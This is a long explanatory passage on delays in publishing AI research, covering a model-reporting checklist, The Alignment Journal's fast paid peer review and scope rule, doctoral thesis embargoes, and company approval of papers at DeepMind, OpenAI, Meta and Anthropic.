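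Gringras and Salahshoor have drafted a checklist, VERSIO-AI, with 13 items on the model, its settings and the claims based on it. They want journals to reject a paper without review if it fails any of three items. The paper must name the exact model version. It must state what its claims are about, such as the best AI available or a cheaper tier, and the tested model must fit that description. It must also state whether the model's reasoning mode was on or off. This would add about two sentences to most papers.

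The authors haven't settled on these three items, however. Under a separate specification of the same checklist, journals would reject papers that omit the model version or the date of testing. The rule that includes the date is better for anyone concerned with delay. Without test dates, Gringras and Salahshoor's own estimate of the median gap could fall anywhere between about 4 and 15 points. A date also lets readers calculate how long a result took to reach them, which no other item on the checklist does.

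Researchers have to repeat a test on a newer model to learn whether its result still holds, because dates and version numbers can't show this. Only 3 of Iacono's 40 publications clearly did so. Repeating a whole study after every release would be expensive, so Iacono suggests that authors choose a small set of cases in advance, including difficult and safety-critical ones, and rerun only those on the new model. They would publish the outcome as a dated supplement and leave the original analysis unchanged. This is a sensible compromise, but nobody has shown that a small rerun reliably predicts the result of a full one.

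Some studies can't be repeated on the newest model. Betley and colleagues, for example, couldn't fine-tune GPT-5, but they otherwise kept up well with new releases. Their Nature article appeared almost eleven months after their preprint and tested GPT-4.1, which was then nine months old. That was slightly younger than GPT-4o, which they tested in the preprint, had been when the preprint appeared.

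Authors who cannot rerun their tests can still add what Iacono calls a frontier note when a journal accepts their paper. The note lists models released since the tests and the conclusions those models might affect. A frontier note in the emergent misalignment article could have mentioned GPT-5.

Trials with human participants pose a harder problem, because researchers can't cheaply recruit the same number of people again. Bin Tareaf and colleagues suggest designing trials that let researchers replace the model partway through. This would keep the system current, but the results would mix the effects of two systems, and researchers would need more participants to separate those effects.

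Authors can also aim for claims that outlast any one model, as The Alignment Journal, a new journal for safety research, requires. Gabashvili warns against judging a study's quality by how new its model is, since that would discourage people from repeating earlier work or deliberately studying an older model. Safety researchers often have good reason to study older models. To find out whether a new model has lost a weakness that its predecessor had, they need a reliable measurement of the predecessor.

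## The Alignment Journal: an attempt at peer review in about a month

The Alignment Journal is a new peer-reviewed journal for research on alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to act in line with human values. Its founders, Jess Riedel and Dan MacKinlay, want to publish papers about a month after submission, though they don't expect to manage that at first. The median wait for journal articles on language models is four and a half months.

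Alignment researchers now publish at machine-learning conferences and on online forums, and the journal's founders see faults in both. Conferences offer formal review, but the founders consider them slow, with rushed and weakly motivated reviewers who reward better benchmark scores over better understanding. Forums publish at once, and a few popular posts get close scrutiny, but most get little expert criticism, and universities don't count forum comments as review.

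The founders chose a journal over another conference mainly so that authors could submit at any time. On October 29, 2026, the Reinforcement Learning Journal (2026), which had reviewed its papers through an annual conference, also adopted year-round submissions in place of its single deadline. Its editors explained that when all the papers arrive together, they end up assigning reviewers by availability, not necessarily by expertise.

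### Progress so far

In September 2026 the Alignment Journal began inviting selected authors to submit, and it planned to open submissions to everyone in October. It opened them on October 22 with a post, *The Alignment Journal* (MacKinlay, Murfet and colleagues, 2026). That day its homepage listed four papers under review and none published. The four papers needed nine reviewers in total and had three.

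The founders have promised to publish their turnaround times, but they had none to report because the journal had not yet published any papers. A paper submitted on opening day that found reviewers immediately would have had a nominal four-week deadline of November 19 for its first reviews, so early December is too soon to judge the one-month goal.

The goal of peer review in about a month looks hard to reach if reviewers take the full four weeks they are allowed, because editors must first recruit them and authors must revise afterwards. If recruitment and revision take only a week each, reviewers have about two weeks. Recruitment can be slow. In a survey that the Alignment Journal cites, 75 percent of editors chose finding willing reviewers as the hardest part of their job.

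### From submission to publication

Authors must post a preprint under their own names, on arXiv or one of four other servers. The journal therefore can't keep a finding from the public while it reviews the paper, so faster review shortens only the time between the first public version and the peer-reviewed version.

The Alignment Journal makes an exception for types of paper that the appropriate server doesn't accept. This matters for surveys and position papers, for which arXiv demands proof of peer review. One of the four papers under review in October, *Superalignment Anti-Literature Review*, surveys methods for controlling superintelligent AI and their limitations. Acceptance by the journal would presumably provide the proof arXiv requires for such a survey.

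An editor screens each submission and rejects unsuitable ones without review. The journal lists the rest on its homepage, where any researcher can volunteer to review them. Editors assess volunteers' expertise as they would any other reviewer's. The founders expect people who are curious about a paper to review it better, and they point to SciPost Physics, a successful journal that also invites reports from any researcher. The drawback for authors is that anyone can infer a rejection or withdrawal when a listed paper never appears in the journal. The founders reply that several successful conferences already make rejections public.

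Reviewers stay anonymous during the review, and their discussion with the authors is private. If the editors accept the paper, one reviewer writes a "reviewer abstract" (now called a review summary on the homepage) of one to three paragraphs, describing the paper's contribution, its weaknesses, and who would benefit from reading it. Authors can ask for changes and, if they can't reach agreement, withdraw the paper.

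In an early trial of the idea, the philosopher Daniel Herrmann wrote the reviewer abstract for a decision-theory paper by Abram Demski. Herrmann told readers that the theorems rely on strong assumptions and that the main contribution is conceptual clarification. An outsider can learn much more from this than from knowing only that the paper was accepted.

### Paying reviewers to be quick

In April 2026 the founders proposed a payment scheme as a starting point. A reviewer would earn a base of $100 plus $20 per page, excluding appendices, or $500 for a 20-page paper. The editor would double that base for an excellent review. The reviewer would also earn $100 for each week they finished ahead of the four-week deadline, and $300 for writing the reviewer abstract.

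| 20-page paper | Standard review, one week early | Excellent review, two weeks early, with reviewer abstract |
|---|---|---|
| Base | $500 | $500 |
| Quality | $0 | $500 |
| Speed | $100 | $200 |
| Reviewer abstract | $0 | $300 |
| Total | $600 | $1,500 |

For a paper of this length, an excellent rating earns a reviewer as much as submitting five weeks early would, which is impossible with a four-week deadline. A reviewer who wants the most money should therefore take the time to be thorough. The founders consider an average of about $3,000 per paper reasonable because they estimate that a typical American research paper costs $50,000 to $200,000 to produce. The payment amounts may have changed since April, but the homepage confirms that the journal pays reviewers, with a bonus for being early.

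The founders had already tried paying reviewers on a smaller scale. Their first attempt at publishing alignment papers, the Proceedings of ILIAD, collected workshop papers from a 2024 conference. It took more than eight months to produce nine papers, partly because the organizers assigned reviews to the submitting authors at random, often outside their expertise. For the next conference, ODYSSEY, in August 2025, they aimed to finish in two months or less. They offered $200 for a useful review and $400 for an excellent one, plus $100 for the reviewer abstract. In total, this cost about $850 per paper.

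The first reviews at ODYSSEY came in promptly, but follow-up responses after the conference were slower. The founders caution that the conference deadline may have motivated reviewers as much as the money did. As of April 2026, they had neither made the payments nor surveyed the reviewers. ODYSSEY is therefore weak evidence that payment speeds up review, but it suggests that the exchange between reviewers and authors is the slow part. The speed bonus in the April proposal rewards an early first review, which was already fast. The founders have raised the idea of tying pay to the speed of the whole exchange, which would be a better use of the money.

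Stronger evidence comes from medicine. In *Monetary Incentives for Peer Review at a Medical Journal*, Cotton, Alam and colleagues alternated two-week periods in which Critical Care Medicine offered reviewers $250 with periods in which it offered nothing. Reviewers completed 50 percent of the 414 paid requests and 42 percent of the 301 unpaid ones. The median review took 11 days with payment and 12 without, and editors rated the quality the same. Cotton and colleagues also cite an experiment at an economics journal in which a $100 gift card cut the median review time by eight days.

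Payment thus seems to help a journal get reviews, but its effect on speed varies. Both sums were smaller than the Alignment Journal's, and the $250 did not depend on how fast the reviewer worked. Biology Open is a closer comparison. According to The Company of Biologists' *Fast and fair peer review*, it is testing a payment of £220 per manuscript for reviews completed within a set time.

Payment also creates conflicts of interest. Editors decide which reviews are excellent and may favor friends, a real danger in such a small field. Reviewers may suspect that editors pay more for a verdict they like. The founders acknowledge both risks, and also that the scheme could look like a way for researchers to pocket charitable money. At ODYSSEY they promised to pay for positive and negative reviews alike. They say they will change or scrap the payments if the effects are bad, and a member of the advisory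 board may serve as an ombudsman for complaints against senior editors. These precautions are sensible, but a $500 payment for a 20-page review would still depend on one editor's opinion.

Some reviewers can't accept payment, including most who work for government bodies such as the UK AI Security Institute. The journal plans to let them direct the money to a charity, which the founders admit is a much weaker incentive.

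### AI reviewers

The Alignment Journal plans to let authors and reviewers use AI freely, since the founders think a ban would be unenforceable and unwise. Editors will use language models to suggest reviewers and find errors that a human can quickly confirm. The journal may also buy a specialized AI report on each paper for about $30. Reviewers would see this report only after submitting their own, so that it doesn't influence their first judgment.

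The largest trial of AI reviewers took place at AAAI-26, a major general AI conference, where all 22,977 papers sent for full review received one clearly labeled AI review alongside the human ones. The AI reviews gave no score or recommendation. Producing them took less than 24 hours and cost under $1 per paper. In 5,834 survey responses, authors and conference reviewers rated the AI reviews above the human ones on six of nine measures, with the biggest advantage in finding technical errors. But only 13.8 percent of reviewers said the AI review had changed their evaluation. The most common complaint was weak judgment of a paper's novelty and importance. That weakness matters at the Alignment Journal because it accepts papers for insight and value as well as correctness.

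ICLR 2025 used an AI program to improve human reviews. It checked more than 20,000 randomly chosen reviews for vague comments, unprofessional language and questions that the paper already answered, and privately sent suggestions to the reviewers. Of the reviewers who received suggestions, 27 percent revised their reviews. Judges who didn't know which version was which preferred the revised one 89 percent of the time, but the program didn't make reviews faster.

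King and Worthington (2026), in *AI Article Reviews Dominate Human Peer Reviews at Their Best*, found AI reviews better on every measure they could construct than reviews that well-paid experts had written and that editors and authors had judged unusually good. But they also cite a study of 119 articles at the medical journal BMJ Open in which human reviewers raised more detailed and varied points than ChatGPT. If King and Worthington's result holds for alignment papers, a journal could have a good first report within a day. Most of the remaining time would go to revision and to deciding whether the paper is important.

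### The scope rule

Under the Alignment Journal's scope rule, a paper must make a claim whose significance "survives the deletion of any particular model, dataset, or benchmark." Theorems, proofs that some goal is impossible, and conceptual arguments "precise enough to be wrong" all qualify. Experiments are welcome if they test a claim of this kind. The journal also invites rigorous empirical studies of misalignment in the most advanced systems.

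Editors will reject several common kinds of safety paper without review:

- tests of what a model can do or tends to do, unless they come with a theoretical or conceptual advance
- papers that introduce a benchmark or dataset
- attacks on AI systems, and defenses against them, that don't engage with theory
- interpretability results that report what the authors found inside a model without a formal claim about what such findings can establish.

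*General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity*, listed in October, is the kind of paper the rule favors. An earlier theorem established that anyone who questions a sufficiently capable and general agent can approximately reconstruct its environment from the answers. The new paper extends the theorem to agents that act partly at random and can't see everything around them. If the proof is correct, the result will still hold after every current model has gone out of use. A report that a new model has a 27-hour time horizon would fail the rule because the finding is only about that model. The emergent misalignment preprint is harder to classify, but editors might accept it for its broader claim, which held for other models.

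The rule therefore excludes most of the evaluations that go out of date fastest, so the journal is trying to speed up review for the papers that lose least by waiting. An eleven-month review does little harm to a theorem, but by the end of it a capability result may describe a superseded model. Excluding these evaluations does less harm than it seems to, because most of the time between a model's release and a published evaluation of it typically passes before submission. But one-month review would most help researchers who test new models promptly, and they will usually have to submit elsewhere.

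The founders had reasons for the rule other than how quickly results age. They want to understand AI well enough to align future superintelligent systems, which may work quite differently from today's, so they prefer results that don't depend on current designs. They also want to serve work that conferences neglect. When they ran the Proceedings of ILIAD, they generally avoided topics that already had good journals, and gave almost all of interpretability as an example. The rule also has a practical basis, because a journal can review a subject well only if it has an editor who knows it. The founders also fear that even a slight appearance of softness could damage a new journal in a technical field.

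Theoretical work may need formal review more than evaluations do. Anyone with the code and access to the model can rerun a test, but checking a long proof takes an expert hours, and forum readers seldom spend that long. An undetected error in a theorem can also mislead people for longer than an outdated score.

The journal's decision not to accept replications (repeats of earlier experiments) at launch is harder to defend. When a reader asked about it, the founders said they wanted to keep the initial scope narrow and theoretical. They also said they personally thought replications matter less in machine learning than in the physical sciences, but left the question open for the editorial board. The journal does welcome refutations of published results, so a team that repeats an experiment may have a publishable paper if it gets a different answer, but not if it confirms the original result.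 If other journals did the same, readers would often hear about findings that failed on newer models but seldom about those that held.

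## Embargoes on doctoral theses

Unlike the Alignment Journal, universities don't require doctoral students to post a preprint. A graduate can receive the degree and still keep the thesis offline for months or years. UC Davis' *Publishing Options, Embargo, & Copyright Topics* defines an embargo as a period during which the public can see only the title, abstract and citation.

### How a thesis embargo works

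The student usually requests the embargo when submitting the final text. A supervisor or graduate office approves the request if the rules require approval, and the library sets a release date in its online repository. After that date, anyone can normally read the text unless the author has obtained an extension.

For *Access and impact barriers to academic publications* (2023), Rasuli, Schöpfel and colleagues searched the websites of 100 randomly chosen universities and found embargo policies at 43. Embargoes were voluntary at 40 of these universities and required at one. The graduate studies office most often made the final decision, but at seven universities the student's supervisor did.

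Universities differ in how much of an embargoed thesis they leave visible. Oxford removes a title or abstract only in extreme cases, such as a risk of harm to the author or the author's sources. Anyone who finds the abstract can write to the author. At UT Austin (2024), embargoed theses stay inside the submission system, where almost nobody except its administrators can see them, so outsiders may not learn that a thesis exists.

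### The rules at four universities

Berkeley, MIT, Oxford and Cambridge all have researchers working on AI safety, and their rules differ a good deal.

| University | If the student requests no embargo | Ordinary embargo | Longer embargo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Berkeley | Public after filing, under the 2020 policy | Two years, under the 2018 rules | Graduate dean decides, with the committee chair's support |
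| MIT | Public about five weeks after classes end, or a week after the degree if later | Up to 90 days, or 24 months for a book | Vice president for research decides, with the department head's approval |
| Oxford | Public on deposit | Up to three years, with no special permission | Department and graduate studies committee decide |
| Cambridge | Student must choose an access level | 12 months by default | Student may extend to six years in total, with the supervisor's signature |

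Berkeley's position is the least clear. According to the University of California's *Specific Campus Policies and Practices Related to Open Access* (2018), Berkeley withheld every dissertation for two years by default. Under the University of California's *Policy on Open Access for Theses and Dissertations* (2020), which covers Berkeley, a thesis becomes public after filing unless the student obtains an embargo. An automatic embargo seems to conflict with this policy, so Berkeley students presumably now have to request one. Each campus still decides how long an embargo may last.

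MIT is the strictest of the four. MIT Libraries' *MIT Specifications for Thesis Preparation* requires a student who wants the 24-month hold to document that the book can't be published while the thesis is online. During the hold, people with MIT credentials can still read the thesis, and the author may post it on a website at any time without permission.

Oxford and Cambridge leave more to the student. According to Bodleian Libraries' *Submitting your thesis to ORA*, Oxford's three-year embargo falls to 12 months for students funded by UKRI, Britain's main public research funder. Cambridge also warns students about UKRI's 12-month limit. During an ordinary Cambridge embargo, readers can request a copy of the thesis, and the author decides whether to send it.

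### Grounds for an embargo

Patents are a common reason for an embargo because making an invention public can invalidate a later patent application. Another is a book or article in preparation, which a publisher might reject if the thesis is already online. Sponsors may also have supplied confidential information or have a contractual right to review the text.

Universities also accept some security and safety reasons for withholding a thesis. MIT allows a hold when a government sponsor won't permit immediate disclosure, or when a thesis could endanger the author or other people and the student can't rewrite it to remove the danger. Cambridge will keep a thesis offline permanently if releasing it could lead to research participants being imprisoned or if it contains export-controlled information.

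None of the four universities has a rule specifically for dangerous findings about AI. A chapter that gives a working method for defeating a chatbot's safeguards might qualify for a hold under MIT's safety ground. The initial hold would last up to 90 days, which is also the usual deadline for fixing a software flaw.

### How many theses are embargoed

The most detailed figures come from the University of Maryland, which in 2006 began offering embargoes of one or six years. *ETDs in Lock-Down* (Owen, Hackman and Harrod, 2009) reports embargoes on 650 of the 2,050 theses and dissertations submitted from fall 2006 to fall 2008, or 32 percent. About two thirds of the embargoes were for one year.

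| Maryland college | Theses | Embargoed | Six-year embargoes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical and life sciences | 226 | 54% | 26 |
| Arts and humanities | 266 | 41% | 75 |
| Engineering | 526 | 29% | 34 |
| Computer, mathematical and physical sciences | 273 | 23% | 8 |

The 23 percent figure covers mathematicians and physicists as well as computer scientists, so it is only a rough guide to computer science. The figures are also old. Rasuli and colleagues cite a later study in which the embargoed share at Maryland rose from 29 percent in 2006–2007 to 51 percent in 2017–2018, with a growing proportion of long embargoes. Coates (2015) noted in *ETD Embargos* that the use of access restrictions at Auburn University rose every year from 2009 to 2014.

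Owen and colleagues also surveyed Maryland advisors who had approved at least one embargo. Of the 91 who gave a main reason, 34 cited the student's chances of future publication and 20 wanted to protect the work or data, often from competitors. Only 8 mentioned proprietary data and 5 a patent. Another 17 had approved the embargo only because the student asked, and 7 couldn't remember approving one. One of them wrote, "Frankly, I did not know I had approved any embargo." Advisor approval is evidently a weak check on embargoes. Twenty-nine advisors had recommended an embargo to a student who hadn't chosen one, while ten had tried to talk a student out of one.

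### The historians' dispute of 2013

Historians have argued most openly about whether plans to publish justify an embargo. In July 2013 the American Historical Association (2013), the profession's main body in the United States, urged universities to let history graduates embargo digital copies of their dissertations for up to six years.

The association's argument depended on how historians get permanent jobs. Many universities grant tenure only to historians who publish a book within six years of the doctorate, and turning a dissertation into a book often takes five or six years. The association said that university presses were increasingly reluctant to sign such books because readers could get the dissertation free. Libraries had stopped keeping paper copies and were putting dissertations online instead. A graduate forced to post a dissertation online immediately might lose the book contract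 and then the job. Under the proposal, other scholars could still read a paper copy in the library or, where libraries no longer kept paper, a digital copy on campus.

Jaschik's *Embargoes for Dissertations* (2013) reported that some historians objected to the policy as unnecessary and contrary to the scholarly mission of sharing research. Others took it as advice to embargo. The Junto's *A PhD Student's Case for Embargoes* (2013) answered that the association had asked universities to offer a choice, and the association soon said the same. That November, the executive board of the Organization of American Historians also supported leaving the decision to authors, according to History News Network's *OAH Executive Board Issues Statement on Dissertation Embargoes*.

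The factual disagreement was over whether anyone loses a book contract because their dissertation is openly available. The American Historical Association said in its *Statement on Online Dissertation Policies* (2013), a reply to critics, that its claim about publishers came from conversations between some of its members and editors at several presses. Rosemary Joyce, an associate dean at Berkeley, listed the advantages of immediate release in a memo and wrote that the possible disadvantages "remain anecdotal". The University of California still recommends the memo as a summary of the issues.

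Both sides cited the same survey, reported in *Do Open Access Electronic Theses and Dissertations Diminish Publishing Opportunities* (Ramirez, Dalton and colleagues, 2013). In it, 53.7 percent of university press directors said they would always welcome a manuscript revised from an open thesis or would consider it case by case. Critics of the association found this reassuring. The association pointed out that only 9.8 percent had chosen "always welcome", and that 14.6 percent would consider a manuscript only if the thesis had never been online or had been restricted to its own campus.

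The association had the stronger argument, though only on whether authors should be able to choose an embargo. The survey recorded what directors said they would do, and nobody had counted lost contracts. But a historian has one dissertation and a few years to publish it, so even a modest risk of losing a contract is a fair reason to let the author decide, though not to make an embargo the default, as Berkeley did.

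The historians' argument doesn't apply to most AI safety researchers. They are hired mainly for their papers, and the venues that publish them accept work that is already public, as ICML and Nature did with emergent misalignment. Science journals are also more willing than university presses to consider work from openly available theses. Ramirez, McMillan and colleagues (2014) found that 51.4 percent of respondents welcomed manuscripts drawn from open theses, and another 29.1 percent would accept revised ones under certain conditions. The argument still applies to a philosopher or historian of AI who needs to publish a book.

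### What an embargo would withhold in AI safety

Many machine learning theses consist largely of papers the student has already released, with an introduction and some connecting text, so an embargo on such a thesis withholds very little. Alexander Turner's *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence*, an Oregon State University thesis, appeared on arXiv in June 2022. Turner and co-authors also posted its main results as separate preprints.

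| Result in the thesis | Preprint | Months before the thesis |
|---|---|---|
| A method that discourages an AI agent from changing what it could achieve later, tested in small grid worlds | February 2019 | 40 |
| A proof that the best strategies for most goals tend to seek power, for instance by avoiding shutdown | December 2019 | 30 |
| The method from 2019 in larger simulated environments | June 2020 | 24 |
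| A formal account of the problem of avoiding side effects | June 2022 | 0 |
| An extension of the power-seeking proof to agents that don't choose the best strategy | June 2022 | 0 |

If Oregon State had embargoed its copy, readers would still have had the first three results, which had been public for at least two years. They would also have had the other two if the authors had still posted the preprints. The embargo would then have withheld little more than the introduction and the discussion connecting the papers.

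Dylan Hadfield-Menell's Berkeley thesis, *The Principal-Agent Alignment Problem in Artificial Intelligence* (2021), draws on preprints about machines that learn what people want by cooperating with them (June 2016), machines that let people switch them off (November 2016), and the damage done by pursuing an incomplete goal (February 2021). A two-year embargo on the thesis would not have kept these preprints from the public.

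However, both theses are public, and students who post every paper early may be the least likely to request an embargo. An embargoed thesis could well contain more unpublished work than either of these. Embargoes matter most for chapters that never became papers, such as failed experiments and long descriptions of method. Twelve months is a long delay for this material, which can save another group months of work.

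Nobody has published a count of embargoed AI safety theses. The Maryland figures can't be used to estimate one, because the share of theses embargoed ranged from 7 percent in architecture to 54 percent in chemistry and the life sciences, and safety researchers have their own publishing habits. Researchers could make a partial count at universities that leave abstracts visible, but it would miss theses that universities hide completely.

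### Industry-sponsored doctorates

An embargo is more likely to keep findings private when a sponsor controls the student's data, because the confidentiality agreement that delays the thesis can also cover the preprints. One Maryland advisor said a sponsor had asked for a limited period of protection before the release of a thesis that relied on its proprietary information. Of the eight advisors who gave proprietary data as their main reason for an embargo, seven worked in science or engineering.

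Universities handle these agreements differently. MIT's general policy is against students doing thesis research on campus if the results may not be published, and it expects sponsors to finish any review before the student submits. WPI, a technical university in Massachusetts, offers an alternative to embargoing the whole thesis: a hold of up to 180 days in which the sponsor, author and advisor can remove confidential passages. This is better for readers because they get most of the text within six months.

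Oxford always grants a restriction when confidentiality was a condition of access to material in the thesis. The restriction can cover only a single image or chapter. Cambridge has a separate category for theses that are sensitive for a fixed time, such as those subject to a non-disclosure agreement. A degree committee must approve the restriction, and the public record then has no abstract and no way to request a copy.

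Suppose an AI company lets a Cambridge doctoral student test an unreleased model under an agreement that embargoes the thesis, and the student finds that a common method of monitoring the model fails. If the agreement also covers papers, the student can't post a preprint. Other researchers would see only the thesis's catalog entry, and might spend a year testing the same method without knowing that it had already failed.

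## Google DeepMind's six-month embargo and company approval of papers

A company can hold back anything its researchers write at work. Google DeepMind, Google's main AI laboratory, reviews its researchers' papers before release. In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that the laboratory had also begun delaying some of them for six months.

DeepMind has not published the policy, so outsiders know about it mainly from unnamed staff who spoke to the newspaper. A security researcher who had resigned a month earlier also complained publicly about the approval process.

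### The Financial Times report

The newspaper based its story on accounts from seven current and former DeepMind scientists, according to The Next Web's *DeepMind’s new research restrictions threaten AI innovation, warns Iris.ai CEO* (2025). *Google’s DeepMind slows research publications to maintain AI edge* (2025) summarized the story as saying that DeepMind now held certain papers for six months and required authors to obtain several approvals. The embargo applied to "strategic" papers on generative AI.

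The aim was to stop rivals from profiting from Google's ideas, as they had before. In 2017 Google researchers openly published the Transformer, a neural network design. Márquez points out in *A Google Innovation Was Crucial for the GPT Models* that it became a fundamental part of OpenAI's models. One DeepMind researcher told the Financial Times that it was hard to imagine the company releasing the Transformer paper now.

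The newspaper also described two papers that DeepMind had blocked altogether. One showed that Google's Gemini model was less capable or less safe than its rivals. The other revealed weaknesses in OpenAI's ChatGPT, and DeepMind reportedly worried that publishing it would look like a hostile act. Sherwood News' *Google’s DeepMind is withholding AI research for competitive advantage* also mentions both kinds of work.

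A person close to DeepMind disputed the account of the ChatGPT paper, telling the Financial Times that the company doesn't block papers on security flaws and publishes them after giving the maker a chance to fix the problem. According to the summary in *Google DeepMind is losing its grip on elite AI talent* (Nolan, 2026), DeepMind officially replied that it remained committed to publishing and was updating its policies to preserve its teams' ability to contribute to research. This reply confirms a policy change but not the six-month embargo.

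The evidence that DeepMind tightened its rules is fairly good, since several people described the tighter rules and the company acknowledged new policies. The evidence about the two blocked papers is weaker, because outsiders haven't read either one and DeepMind may have had sound scientific objections.

A six-month embargo is long enough to change how a subject develops. Under one, Betley and colleagues' emergent misalignment preprint would have appeared in late August 2025 instead of February. At least five of the six main follow-up studies had come out by then. The wait could exceed six months if the embargo starts when the last approver agrees to a paper rather than when the authors finish it.

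Some criticism of the embargo went further than the reported facts. Anita Schjøll Abildgaard, who runs the Norwegian AI company Iris.ai, told The Next Web that under the new rules DeepMind would be unlikely to release a project as important as AlphaFold so readily. The reported embargo covers strategic work in generative AI, so it might not apply to AlphaFold, which predicts the structure of proteins.

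### Whether the embargo covers safety papers

A study of how to stop Gemini from helping criminals is clearly about generative AI, so the embargo applies if DeepMind considers the study strategic. The company hasn't said publicly whether it considers safety research strategic.

DeepMind has kept publishing safety papers. In the same week as the Financial Times story, it released a 145-page paper on the dangers of AI that matches human skills (Nolan, 2025, *Google DeepMind 145-page paper predicts AGI will match human skills by 2030*). In July 2025, Rohin Shah, a DeepMind research scientist, posted about work on detecting scheming, and on November 4 about a paper on training Gemini 2.5 Flash to flatter users less and to resist jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model to ignore its safety rules. DeepMind has since published a plan for catching AI agents that work against their users.

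The Gemini 2.5 Flash paper was probably not held for the full six months. Google first offered the model to the public in mid-April 2025. To have waited six months by November 4, the paper would have had to be ready by May 4, less than three weeks after the model's release. That is possible, because DeepMind's staff can use models before the public can.

However, one paper isn't enough to show that the whole field is exempt. These papers are also weak evidence of how DeepMind treats unwelcome results, because a company has good reason to release a safety plan or a method that improves its product.

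The best first-hand evidence comes from Nicholas Carlini, who studies attacks on machine-learning systems and left DeepMind in March 2025 after seven years at Google. In *Career Update* (2025), he wrote that getting papers approved had become "considerably more difficult" over several years because the leadership didn't share his belief that research on security flaws should be open by default, or that scientific papers should be free of public relations and legal hedging. He did not mention an embargo and deliberately left out the details of the internal complaints.

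Carlini's record also shows why a list of published papers is a poor test of a company's openness. Carlini's papers had come out only because Carlini was willing to force them through regardless of the rules, though to outsiders, Carlini wrote, "it might look like I've been publishing just fine". A junior researcher might not have dared to do the same, or might have failed.

DeepMind's safety staff gave a milder account shortly before Carlini left. They acknowledged that bureaucracy added significant delays and that there were sometimes attempts to block things for silly reasons, but said they could usually get the right decision by appealing to more senior people. They were recruiting at the time, so they had a reason to play down the problem.

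The evidence suggests that DeepMind does not automatically hold safety papers for six months, but that these papers must pass company approval, and that approval has become harder to get, at least for security work. Nolan described the embargo again in August 2026 and reported no change to it.

Google has also been late with safety information outside research papers. At an international summit in 2024, it promised to report publicly on its models' capabilities and risks. Fortune (2025) reported that Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025 without a model card, the document that explains how a company built and tested a model. Google published a simplified six-page card three weeks later, and British lawmakers accused the company of a breach of trust. This delay was arguably worse than the embargo on papers, because people were already using the model.

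### The "Stochastic Parrots" dispute

Google's best-known dispute over paper approval took place in 2020. Timnit Gebru, who co-led the company's AI ethics team, wrote a paper with Google colleagues and outside academics on the risks of large language models, including their energy use and the biases they learn from their training text. After the group submitted it to a conference, managers told Gebru to withdraw it or remove the Google employees' names. Gebru asked for an explanation and set conditions for staying. Google said it had accepted Gebru's resignation, but Gebru called it a firing.

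Jeff Dean, then head of Google's AI research, told staff that the authors had shared the paper only a day before the deadline, although Google required two weeks for such reviews. Dean also said the paper ignored relevant research, such as work on making models more efficient. Gebru's colleagues answered that Google didn't enforce the two-week requirement and that authors often gave reviewers a day's notice or less.

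If they were right, the important question was why managers enforced the rule against this paper. A company can use a deadline it usually overlooks as a pretext for stopping a paper it dislikes. Dean's objection that the paper left out research was a legitimate scientific criticism, but authors can usually address that kind of criticism by adding a few paragraphs.

*On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* appeared at the conference in March 2021 anyway. Some of its authors were academics who didn't work for Google, so Google could not withdraw it alone. The dispute delayed the paper little, if at all, but Gebru lost her job over it. Working with a university can keep a company from blocking a finding without protecting the employee who helped make it.

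### Other companies

Other AI companies also restrict publishing. Semafor's *Google DeepMind’s Demis Hassabis and the paradox of AI progress* observed in January 2026 that AI companies were withholding research they might once have shared.

The most detailed allegations against OpenAI concern economics rather than safety. In December 2025, WIRED cited four people close to the situation in reporting that the company had become reluctant to publish research on AI's negative effects, such as job losses. At least two employees had left over the matter, according to Gizmodo's *OpenAI Accused of Self-Censoring Research That Paints AI In a Bad Light*. One of them, Tom Cunningham, wrote in an internal message that the economic research team was in effect becoming OpenAI's advocacy arm. He now works at METR.

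OpenAI replied that it had only expanded the team's scope, according to the WIRED summary in CleanTechnica's *OpenAI Pushing Propaganda Over Research, Researchers Who Quit Argue* (2025). But the critics have some support from Gizmodo's report that the team's head, the economist Aaron Chatterji, answered to Chris Lehane, OpenAI's chief of global affairs and a veteran of political damage control. Researchers on the team could reasonably expect someone to weigh the political effect of their findings.

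In April 2026 OpenAI's economists published a study of job losses, a subject the company had allegedly avoided. According to Morningstar, they found that 18 percent of American jobs were at relatively higher risk in the near term, and that even among those, reorganization or expansion was more likely than outright job losses. The study shows that OpenAI will publish on the subject, but it doesn't refute the allegation, because a biased approval process would also let a reassuring result through.

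Complaints about research on AI policy and safety at OpenAI are older. Miles Brundage, who led the company's policy research, left in October 2024. eWeek's *OpenAI Researcher Leaves, Accusing Company of Silencing Research* reports his complaint that it had become difficult to publish on some subjects he cared about. He attributed this to the company's prominence, which led people to review its output from many angles. If legal, policy and communications staff can each stop a paper, at least one of them is likely to object to a controversial one, so publishing can become difficult without any single censor.

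Fortune (2024) reported that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had berated Helen Toner, then a board member, for co-writing a safety paper that implicitly criticized the company. Disputes about what OpenAI's staff may tell outsiders have continued, and in October 2026 the company dismissed three safety researchers for what it called a breach of trust.

Meta's Fundamental AI Research group (FAIR) had been an unusually open laboratory. In the fall of 2025, The Information reported that Meta had added a further review before the group could publish. Two people described the new review, and six said that members of the group saw it as a restriction on their freedom. Meta was also pushing the group to contribute more to products and spend less time on publications that might help competitors.

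According to heise online's *FAIR*, a Meta spokesperson replied that "we have not prevented researchers from publishing." Both accounts can be true, since an extra review can slow papers down without blocking any. Yann LeCun, who had co-founded the group, was so annoyed that he talked of resigning as its chief scientist. That November he told staff that he would leave to start a company, according to Bloomberg's *Meta AI Pioneer LeCun Announces Exit, Plans New Startup* (2025). He also disagreed with Meta about the direction of AI research, so the review alone does not explain his departure.

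Anthropic has the best reputation of the four companies on this point, though the evidence is thin. Carlini moved there from DeepMind after more than twenty hours of conversations with its staff, who said that Anthropic keeps work on better models and products private but thinks it should publish safety work because safety shouldn't be a competitive advantage. Carlini wrote this before starting the job and acknowledged that he had received assurances other people might not get. When a safety finding contains commercial secrets, Anthropic withholds the secrets, as its redactions to METR's assessment show.

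### Reasons for and against approval

Companies have good reasons to read their employees' papers before release. A paper on a model's weaknesses may reveal how the company trained the model, contain a working attack, or disclose a customer's confidential information. Colleagues who know the system can also catch errors that an outside referee would miss.

Requiring company approval may even increase the amount of safety research. Outsiders can rarely examine unreleased models, and a company that couldn't check papers for trade secrets might keep its own safety researchers away from those models too. Clear rules also prevent wasted effort. A person close to DeepMind told the Financial Times that its changes were meant to help researchers who had grown frustrated working on papers the company would never approve.

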